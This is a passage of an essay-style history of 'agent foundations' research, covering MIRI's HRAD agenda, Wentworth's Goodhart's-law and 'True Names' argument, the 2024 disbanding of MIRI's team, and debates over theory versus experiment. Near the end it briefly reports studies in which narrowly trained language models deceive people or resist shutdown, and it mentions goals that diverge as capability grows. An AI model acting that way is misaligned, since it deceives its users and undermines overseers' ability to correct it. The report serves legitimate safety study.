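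The deconfusion argument, which is much stronger, is that nobody can align advanced AI while still confused about agency, and that working on the confusion directly will reduce it. The result can be a rough theory or no finished theory. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied that machine learning research also reduces confusion, and that cognitive psychology might too.

Precise specification requires a theory exact enough to build an agent from the ground up, so that its designers know how it reasons. Building one such agent would be enough. Demski expected people to be able to do this eventually, but he did not say it was the goal of his own work. The argument depends on a precise theory existing and being usable in practice. Dewey's doubts about AIXI and about the difficulty of approximating an ideal theory are relevant to whether such a theory would be usable.

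The argument from prediction is the most ambitious, because it requires a theory that can roughly predict what any agent will do, even an opaque neural network. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who argued for HRAD on this basis, though some critics seemed to assume that MIRI did. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, did hold the view. One commenter on Rice's post called the goal too ambitious, because computer scientists have proved that no general method can determine how an arbitrary program behaves. Wentworth wanted a less exact theory, one that was predictive in roughly the sense that statistical mechanics is. Statistical mechanics adds no new laws to quantum mechanics, but without it physicists could predict little of interest about large systems.

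Rice and Manheim summed up the case for prioritizing HRAD as a logical formula. It requires that AI safety matters, that research on machine learning safety is unlikely to succeed, and that at least one of the arguments from deconfusion, precise specification and prediction holds. Precise specification and prediction both need a precise theory of rationality, so a critic who denies that such a theory exists has only the deconfusion argument left to answer.

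Rice and Manheim called a theory precise if people can build on it for two or more levels. Their example was the attempt to derive economics from individual preferences, going up through markets to inflation and recessions. An imprecise theory, like a good analogy, is useful only for the next level up. Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, expected MIRI's theories to always be imprecise. He also thought they were too far from the design of advanced AI, because a theory of rationality would have to inform machine learning, which would then have to inform that design. This objection also applies to deconfusion. Shah made an exception for confusions about AI safety itself, such as the belief that people could simply unplug a dangerous system, because clearing those up helps directly.

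Paul Christiano's suspicion that good reasoning is "messy" supports the same conclusion as Shah's. But logical induction is a precise, if impractical, theory of at least one part of reasoning. It is evidence that precise theories of reasoning exist, though much weaker evidence that engineers can build on them.

### Wentworth's argument from Goodhart's law

Wentworth thought nobody had plainly explained why alignment should depend on questions as abstract as what an agent is. Wentworth's *Why Agent Foundations?* (2022) starts from a deliberately naive proposal in which people label plans and outcomes as good or bad, and developers train an AI system to pursue the good ones.

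The plan can fail in two ways, and in both the results look fine at first. People sometimes label bad things as good, so the system learns to produce whatever looks good to them. Even with perfect labels, the system may learn a goal that matches them only in the situations that came up during training. For example, evolution selected humans for having descendants, but humans invented condoms so they could have sex without conceiving.

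Neither flaw matters much until a system optimizes hard. Wentworth told a story about a Soviet factory that was rewarded for the number of nails it made, so it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. When the planners switched to rewarding total weight, it made big lumps of steel. This is Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart first stated it about statistical regularities, which he said tend to "collapse once pressure is placed upon" them for purposes of control, as worded in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018). *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) later studied the effect in systems that learn from a numerical reward, where the law predicts that optimizing an imperfect reward beyond some critical point worsens performance on the real goal. In Wentworth's example, a powerful system told to make things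 look good might build a world that is all facade, perhaps with no living people behind it.

Wentworth's remedy was to find better definitions. Suppose engineers want to stop a device from leaking its internal signals by radio, so they design it to have zero correlation between the radio signal and the internal one. An adversary can still recover information from subtler statistics. For example, let the internal signal *X* be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the leaked signal be *Y* = *X*². Both *X* and *XY* = *X*³ average 0, so the correlation is zero. But *Y* still reveals information about *X*, because *X* must be 0 when *Y* is 0 and either −1 or 1 when *Y* is 1.

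Mutual information measures this leak as the average number of bits that one signal reveals about the other. Before seeing *Y*, the adversary lacks log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits about *X*. With probability 1/3, *Y* is 0 and reveals all of them. With probability 2/3, *Y* is 1 and reveals 0.585 bits, leaving 1 bit of uncertainty between two values. The average is (1/3 × 1.585) + (2/3 × 0.585) ≈ 0.918 bits. If the engineers could make the mutual information zero, the adversary could learn nothing about *X* from *Y* alone.

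Wentworth used the term True Name for a mathematical definition that still captures the intended concept under strong optimization. A True Name of human values, or of something that reliably points to them, would address the bad labels. True Names of "goal" and "optimizer" would let designers inspect a trained system for unintended goals.

The search then leads back to subjects much like those in *Embedded Agency*. In the comments, Wentworth imagined a philosopher who says that Alice and Bob both want an apple. To state that mathematically, a researcher needs a definition of wanting. The standard definition refers to variables in Alice's model of the world, so the researcher must also explain what makes one of those variables stand for a real apple.

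A True Name should appear wherever the concept does, so researchers can look for it in many kinds of system. In the podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (AXRP, 2022), Wentworth discussed agency in *E. coli* bacteria and in financial markets. His test for a candidate definition was to show, by both proof and experiment, that whatever fits it also has the other properties people expect of the concept.

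### Objections to True Names

One commenter objected that nobody can confirm zero mutual information from measurements. If two people each toss a fair coin three times, both may get heads, heads, tails. The coins are independent, but an estimate from those tosses alone gives 0.918 bits, the same as for *X* and *Y* above.

Wentworth replied that a proxy need not be exact. If it is never wrong by more than ε, then at worst it scores the best option ε too low and another option ε too high, so following it loses at most 2ε. With ε = 1, for example, options worth 100 and 98 could both score 99, and choosing the second would lose 2. Goodhart's law therefore does serious damage only when the proxy is badly wrong somewhere, typically in unfamiliar conditions that nobody checked and that strong optimization leads to. In Wentworth's words, such problems are "about generalization, not approximation".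 Even large errors are sometimes harmless. Drake Thomas and a coauthor proved that if a proxy equals true utility plus an independent error, and extreme utilities are more common than extreme errors, then utility still grows without limit as selection for the proxy gets stronger.

The commenter was not satisfied, because a finite sample cannot put a firm bound on mutual information either. A defender answered that no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will run forever, yet programmers routinely write programs that don't. Designers can rely on their knowledge of how they built a thing as well as on measurements of it. Another participant added that engineers work to tolerances, and that a thick enough lead wall will block a radio signal for practical purposes, at least against an adversary of limited ability. These answers are good for radio shielding but less reassuring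 for a trained neural network, whose designers did not choose its parts and often cannot say what those parts do.

A different commenter found a gap in the definition. Suppose the secret is one random bit, the device's power use reveals a second, independent bit, and the radio signal is 1 when the two bits differ and 0 when they match. Neither the radio signal nor the power use alone reveals anything about the secret, but an adversary who observes both can work it out exactly. The engineers should have required zero mutual information between the secret and everything the adversary can observe. Wentworth's showcase example therefore needed correcting, though the concept still holds.

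The first commenter also pointed out that the radio example concerns defense against an enemy, which resembles containing an already hostile AI system, while alignment is supposed to produce a system that is on people's side. A defender had made the same distinction to explain why small imperfections might be tolerable, since a friendly system would not look for them. He then conceded that Wentworth "did not actually provide an argument" that researchers could achieve alignment by finding True Names, though he still thought the approach made sense for reasons of his own. The lack of such an argument is the most important gap in the post. Mutual information shows that some intuitive concepts have robust definitions, and Wentworth listed others, including force, temperature and probability, but it remains a guess that human values or goals have them too.

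Several commenters doubted it for values in particular. One argued that people's preferences are messy, and so is the line between their real values and their biases. Wentworth replied that what makes a nail valuable is complicated too, but competitive markets and reputations reliably produce good nails, and both have a clean mathematical theory. He had once thought biology was hopelessly messy and had changed his mind. Another commenter argued that values are different because even a complete record of someone's conflicting preferences would not settle which of them an AI system should act on. Better mathematics could make the options clearer, but the choice would still depend on what the system ought to do.

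Other critics thought that Wentworth offered too stark a choice between True Names and luck. He had admitted that people made good nails and secure ciphers long before they had the theory, but added that they also got markets and encryption wrong repeatedly, often with disastrous results. One commenter preferred to ask how strong human oversight has to be before a system does what its overseers intend. If very little is enough, alignment takes almost no extra work. If no amount is enough, people need True Names. If the requirement is somewhere in between, better versions of ordinary training and monitoring may be enough. This framing is more useful because researchers can partly investigate how much oversight is needed. Wentworth's best reply is that both of the failures he describes look like success at first, so overseers may overestimate how well they are doing.

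### Narrow and broad senses of "agent foundations"

By this time people were using "agent foundations" both for the 2014 agenda and for research on subjects as far from it as bacteria and markets. The ambiguity had caused a misunderstanding after *MIRI 2020 updates and strategy* reported that the institute was regrouping. A LessWrong user took this to mean that MIRI had given up its main approach, and asked for others in *What are some alternative approaches to agent foundations*. The user applied the term to any research into how agency works at a basic level, which excluded methods that treat a machine learning system as a black box. One respondent proposed starting with viruses and cells and working up, on the grounds that an organism's defenses against cancer solve a version of the subsystem problem.

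Bensinger replied that MIRI was still working on agent foundations, a term he said he used in two narrower senses. The first was work on the original agenda, including work that applied HRAD's perspective to correction and value learning. The second was work on the problems in *Embedded Agency*, which he described as mostly the same agenda plus subsystem alignment. The user then edited the question to say "understanding agency" instead.

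Bensinger said the name was chosen partly to keep MIRI's two agendas distinct and partly because some people, he thought including Stuart Russell, found it a clearer description. He suggested that "agency foundations" might have been even better. The aim was to understand the components of agency, such as reasoning, planning and self-modeling, and he thought developers almost certainly should not make their first advanced AI systems agents in every sense.

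## 2023 to 2026: MIRI closes its team and others carry on the name

By the time Bensinger explained the term, agent foundations was no longer MIRI's main project, and by mid-2024 it was not a MIRI project at all. In a strategy update in early 2024, MIRI said that from 2013 it had focused on agent foundations and on helping the young alignment field outside MIRI get off to a good start. From 2017 to 2020 it put most of its effort into a new, engineering-heavy set of research directions, which Soares said in December 2020 had "largely failed". The agent foundations team continued at the same size through 2021 and 2022, although MIRI did not try to expand it.

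In 2023 MIRI made policy and communications its priority, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. It had less hope than before that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In a poll that fall, its researchers' median forecast was that artificial general intelligence would arrive in nine years. Politicians and the public had also responded better than MIRI expected to warnings about human extinction. Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, went further than the official strategy. They believed that people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting technical alignment.

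One staff member, Lisa Thiergart, dissented in a note to the update. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and suggested drawing on its experience in agent foundations to develop theoretical frameworks that regulators could use for safety standards.

### The team leaves in June 2024

In a newsletter a few months later, MIRI announced that the agent foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave at the end of June and continue as independent researchers. Soares and Yudkowsky had set up the team, but as AI advanced they had become increasingly pessimistic about its work producing significant results in time. MIRI's leaders had considered changing the team's focus, or making it an independent group with its own restricted funding under MIRI's legal and financial umbrella.

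A commenter on the newsletter found the decision surprising. The commenter argued that the point of a pause in AI development is to use the extra time, so an organization campaigning for a pause should want to support research that it thinks people will need during one. Bensinger replied that MIRI still sponsored some alignment research and was open to projects that would be useful only if a pause happened. He said its leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though he considered the field's existence a net benefit.

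MIRI's stated reason was a lack of time, whereas Dewey doubted that the theory would ever apply to real systems. Bensinger's answer suggests that the leaders had limited hopes for this research even if a long pause provided that time.

Another commenter had drafted an open letter against the decision because he wanted the theory to be ready for a time when AI systems could speed up research. After talking with the team, he dropped the letter and concluded that the researchers would be better off raising their own money and setting their own agendas than staying in an organization that had little hope for their work. He was helping them find a legal home, but they had not yet agreed on a leadership structure or a common agenda.

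Grants and donations have since funded Abram Demski's work. In *Understanding Trust project update* (Demski, 2026), he reported that he had funding for 2025 and 2026 and was seeking more for 2027. His recent papers continue the work on Vingean reflection. *Understanding Trust* treated self-modification as a special kind of action whose effects the agent knows for certain. *Communication & Trust* dropped that assumption, so any action might disrupt the agent's own computation. This is closer to the situation of an embedded agent, which can damage itself by accident. Demski's main hope is now condensation, Sam Eisenstat's theory of concepts. He thinks it could help define agency and alignment in a way that still holds when the agent changes how it describes the world. Such a change was the problem for the diamond-making machine in the 2014 agenda.

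### Who uses the name now

Most people now use "agent foundations" in the broad sense. *What's next for the field of Agent Foundations*, a discussion among researchers, defines it as conceptual and formal work on the foundations of agency, intelligent behavior and alignment, and distinguishes this from the "old-school MIRI-type" work based on decision theory and logic. New posts were still appearing under LessWrong's *Agent Foundations* tag in August 2026.

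The term "HRAD" has mostly fallen out of use. Arb Research's survey *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* has an entry for agent foundations but none for HRAD. The plan in that entry still resembles the 2014 agenda: understand what agents are, regardless of what they are made of, find out what is impossible and what is necessary for aligning them, and eventually use this knowledge to design systems that stay safe when they reflect on themselves.

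Arb Research gave no estimate of the field's size and named no funder for it, but estimated the size of several related areas. These figures are rough because the reviewers were not specialists and spent about two hours on each entry. The areas also overlap; Demski, for example, appears under both agent foundations and tiling agents. The last row comes from the survey's data website, Shallow Review.

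| Area | What it studies | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | Agency, optimization, decision theory and related concepts | No estimate |
| Tiling agents | How a system can modify itself without losing its goals | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | How minds form concepts and whether those concepts can be translated (Wentworth's area) | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda | Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of intelligent agents | 3 |
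| Asymptotic guarantees | Proofs that a safety method works if it has enough resources | 5–10 |
| Reverse engineering | How the internal parts of trained neural networks work | 100–200 |

Two British public bodies, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and the UK AI Security Institute, now help fund Kosoy's agenda. ARIA also funds Dovetail, a group led by Alex Altair and Alfred Harwood. *Apply for the 2025 Dovetail fellowship* (Dovetail, 2025) described Dovetail as an agent foundations research group and offered a team of roughly four to six people ten weeks of paid work in graduate-level mathematics, with a possible extension to a year. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) carried a notice for a further round in April 2026, which asked for strong mathematical ability but did not require experience in AI safety. Altair wrote in *Report and retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship*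 (2025) that an earlier three-month project was spent mostly on getting participants up to speed, and that essentially the same thing happened in the first fellowship.

AFFINE, which Mateusz Bagiński created, trains people in alignment theory. It held its first month-long seminar near Prague in April and May 2026, with Demski among the mentors. Bagiński's funding request, *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment*, put the cost at about $180,000 for a seminar and $1.6 million for a full fellowship. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January and hopes eventually to build a hub that supports several research organizations. Orthogonal, a smaller group, still had at least one researcher in July 2026, when allai.events advertised a talk in Finland by an AFFINE organizer working with Orthogonal.

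Some larger efforts are close to the field but not part of it. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and the theory group Timaeus formed a nonprofit called Sequent because they thought alignment was "not on track". They want methods that give more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems than existing methods do.

### Neither ordinary mathematics nor ordinary science

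Altair tried to explain what kind of research this is in *Agent foundations* (Altair, 2025), which he subtitled "not really math, not really science". Mathematicians derive theorems from axioms and don't have to ask whether the axioms describe anything real. Scientists look for a theory that fits what they observe. Altair studies something in the real world, but almost entirely by reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems. He is still unsure which mathematical objects he should prove theorems about.

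Altair could not see how experiments would help at this stage. The powerful agents he wants to understand don't exist yet, and building one to study it would be too dangerous. He also thought existing AI models did not show the phenomenon he was interested in. A chemist needs data to work out how matter behaves, because too many laws are possible. With AI, people already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the learning algorithms, but don't know what follows from them, such as how many of the possible systems would seek power as a means to their goals. Altair therefore thought researchers did not yet understand the facts they already had.

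Altair's model was the theory of computation. Once people had a good definition of computation, they could prove important results without checking them against physical machines. They worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone had a quantum computer. Altair also said that Alan Turing was trying to understand computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters objected that Turing's 1936 paper answered a question in pure logic and that his work on machines came later. Altair said he wasn't very confident about the history. If the commenters are right, Turing's theory proved useful for building computers even though he hadn't developed it for that purpose. Agent foundations researchers have a harder task because they are trying to develop a theory in advance for a particular practical use.

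The longest reply came from an anonymous critic who does not work on AI safety. The critic argued that experiments are how people find out whether a mathematical framework describes anything real, and made several more specific points:

- People remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that never did. Computation may be unusual in having such a clean theory.
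- Researchers do have agents to study, namely humans and current AI models. A theory that says nothing about either gives little reason for confidence about the first powerful AI systems. Soares himself expected those systems to be messy tangles with no clearly separate goal.
- How far a given system behaves like an agent at all is a question of fact. People fit the description in some ways and not in others, and a useful theory would have to predict which.

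Another commenter answered that many basic scientific concepts came from thinking rather than from new data, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, information theory and Schrödinger's prediction that genetic material would be an irregular crystal. The commenter added that most experiments also yield nothing useful, and that a few great successes can make up for many failures. The critic replied that those theories succeeded because scientists tested them and threw out the versions that failed.

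Altair then narrowed his claim. He said he worried constantly about whether his assumptions matched reality, and that once he had a theory making strong claims he would look for ways to apply it. After more than three years he did not have one, and he said he would not be surprised if it took a few more. He also wanted the theory to make testable predictions about current and near-future systems. This seems to conflict with his statement in the post that existing models don't show the phenomenon, but it brings him much closer to the critic. Both think the theory must eventually be tested, but they disagree about how long researchers can sensibly work before then. The critic has a good point that someone with the wrong definitions could spend those years proving true but irrelevant theorems.

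A similar disagreement appears in *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy*. One participant held that no test of behavior can rule out a system that acts well only until it is strong enough to do otherwise. The other agreed that nobody can experiment on a superintelligence that doesn't exist, but thought many researchers in the field wrongly concluded that they could learn almost nothing about one from current systems.

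In a comment on Altair's post, the researcher Cole Wyeth gave one example of a prediction. He had expected language models to approximate Solomonoff induction when they learn a pattern from examples in their input, without further training. In an experiment they did this reasonably well, though Wyeth called the connection "very loose". His result fits Dewey's suggestion that a neural network might approximate Solomonoff induction, but to answer Dewey's doubt that this would explain anything, someone would have to use the theory to predict a failure.

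### Does the field need "more empirical grounding"?

In June 2026 a LessWrong user argued that asking for agent foundations to have more empirical grounding makes no sense. In the user's view, if there is a self-contained theory of agency, as there is of computation, its theorems need no support from experiments, just as building computers adds nothing to the theory of what is computable. If there is no such theory, the user thought people should give up the idea and do empirical work on whatever remains.

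One commenter replied that a theory can be valid without data but must describe actual AI systems to be useful for aligning them. The author answered that researchers might understand some powerful but simply built agents well enough to protect people from more complicated ones.

Critics of agent foundations mostly doubt that its definitions fit the systems people will build, and experiments can help test that, even though the author is right that no experiment can refute a theorem. The author accepted that empirical work could identify which parts of the theory are worth pursuing, but placed that work outside the field. The author also accepted that a general theory might exist and still teach us too little to solve alignment, just as the abstract idea of evolution teaches us little about any particular species. A critic could accept all of this and still ask for experiments to test whether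 the definitions fit.

*Toward a Kantian refutation of Agent Foundations* (2026) asks whether the field's goal can be reached. Its author thinks the goal is so remote that none of the field's progress seems to bring it closer, but notes that people have only failed and given up, without showing that it is impossible. Immanuel Kant argued that there are only three ways to define God and that none of them contains enough to prove that God exists. The author proposes treating agency the same way, by listing every level at which someone could define it and checking whether any definition is rich enough to be useful.

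Computation gives an example of such levels. The most abstract level covers what any machine could compute in principle. The next covers how quickly the work grows with the size of the problem, the third covers what is practical in this universe, and the last covers what a particular chip or brain does. The author suggests locating a theory of alignment among such levels by asking whether it would still work in a universe with different physics but the same mathematics. The post, which its author marked as under major revision, does not carry out the refutation. Bagiński had raised a similar uncertainty in a comment on Altair's post. He thought a theory of agents might turn out like the theory of computation, or like the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate much of the behavior.

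### Using AI to do the mathematics

If AI systems could speed up the research, MIRI's reason for giving up would be weaker. In *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research* (2026), a respondent who works with the researcher David Lorell said models were good at finding known results, sometimes completed proofs that were technically dense but conceptually simple, and had begun to speed up coding a great deal. The respondent called them "almost always useless" for anything novel, saying they produced relevant-sounding words that made no sense together. A later reply said it was too early to judge newer models.

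That assessment is already out of date on mathematical ability, because AI systems solved several famous open problems later in 2026. Researchers are also using them in theoretical work on agents. *Exploring Intrapersonal Game Theory* (2026), a study of agents that work against their own past and future selves, developed its mathematics with "substantial AI assistance". However, famous open problems are already precisely stated, and agent foundations researchers are often still looking for a precise statement of theirs. A computer can check a proof, but it can't check in the same way whether a definition of "aligned" captures what people mean by the word. The 2014 agenda's worry about delegating such problems to machines therefore applies much more to definitions than to theorems.

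### Dewey's expectations and later AI systems

Dewey expected research on learning from people to be more promising than HRAD, and developers did build the leading AI systems largely that way. They train neural networks on enormous amounts of human writing and then adjust them, often using human feedback. Arb Research estimated that more than 500 full-time staff, mostly at AI companies, work on this adjustment, far more than in any area of theory. Much of Dewey's 25% credence that HRAD would apply to advanced AI came from the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike the machine learning of 2017. The leading systems of 2026 are far more capable but still descend from it, so by his reasoning the figure should now be lower.

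Dewey wanted people to demonstrate or approve each step of a system's reasoning, but developers now also reward models for reaching correct answers, which a model can do through steps that nobody has approved. The success of today's systems is therefore only partial evidence for his proposal.

Training of this kind can also have unintended effects, as HRAD's supporters had feared. According to Shallow Review, researchers have found that training a language model on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave much more widely. It may deceive people or resist being shut down, though its training included neither behavior. Like Wentworth's example of evolution and condoms, this shows that a system can learn something different from what its training seemed to teach.

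But HRAD would not necessarily have prevented the problem. Arb Research described one remedy, inoculation prompting, in which developers ask a model to misbehave mildly during training so that it does not become more prone to bad behavior in general. This method does not obviously draw on logical induction or a theory of counterfactuals. The AI company Anthropic also had AI agents search for ways to correct ten kinds of alignment failure. The best method they found for deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger, held up in a separate audit, and did better than ideas from experienced researchers.

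Dewey thought early failures would give researchers a chance to return to the theory if they needed it. Failures have appeared, and most researchers have responded with better training and closer inspection of trained models. So far this has brought real improvements, but only in systems people can still test and correct. Experiments on today's models can't settle whether better training will prevent the failure Soares had in mind, in which a system's goal diverges from the intended one only as the system becomes more capable.
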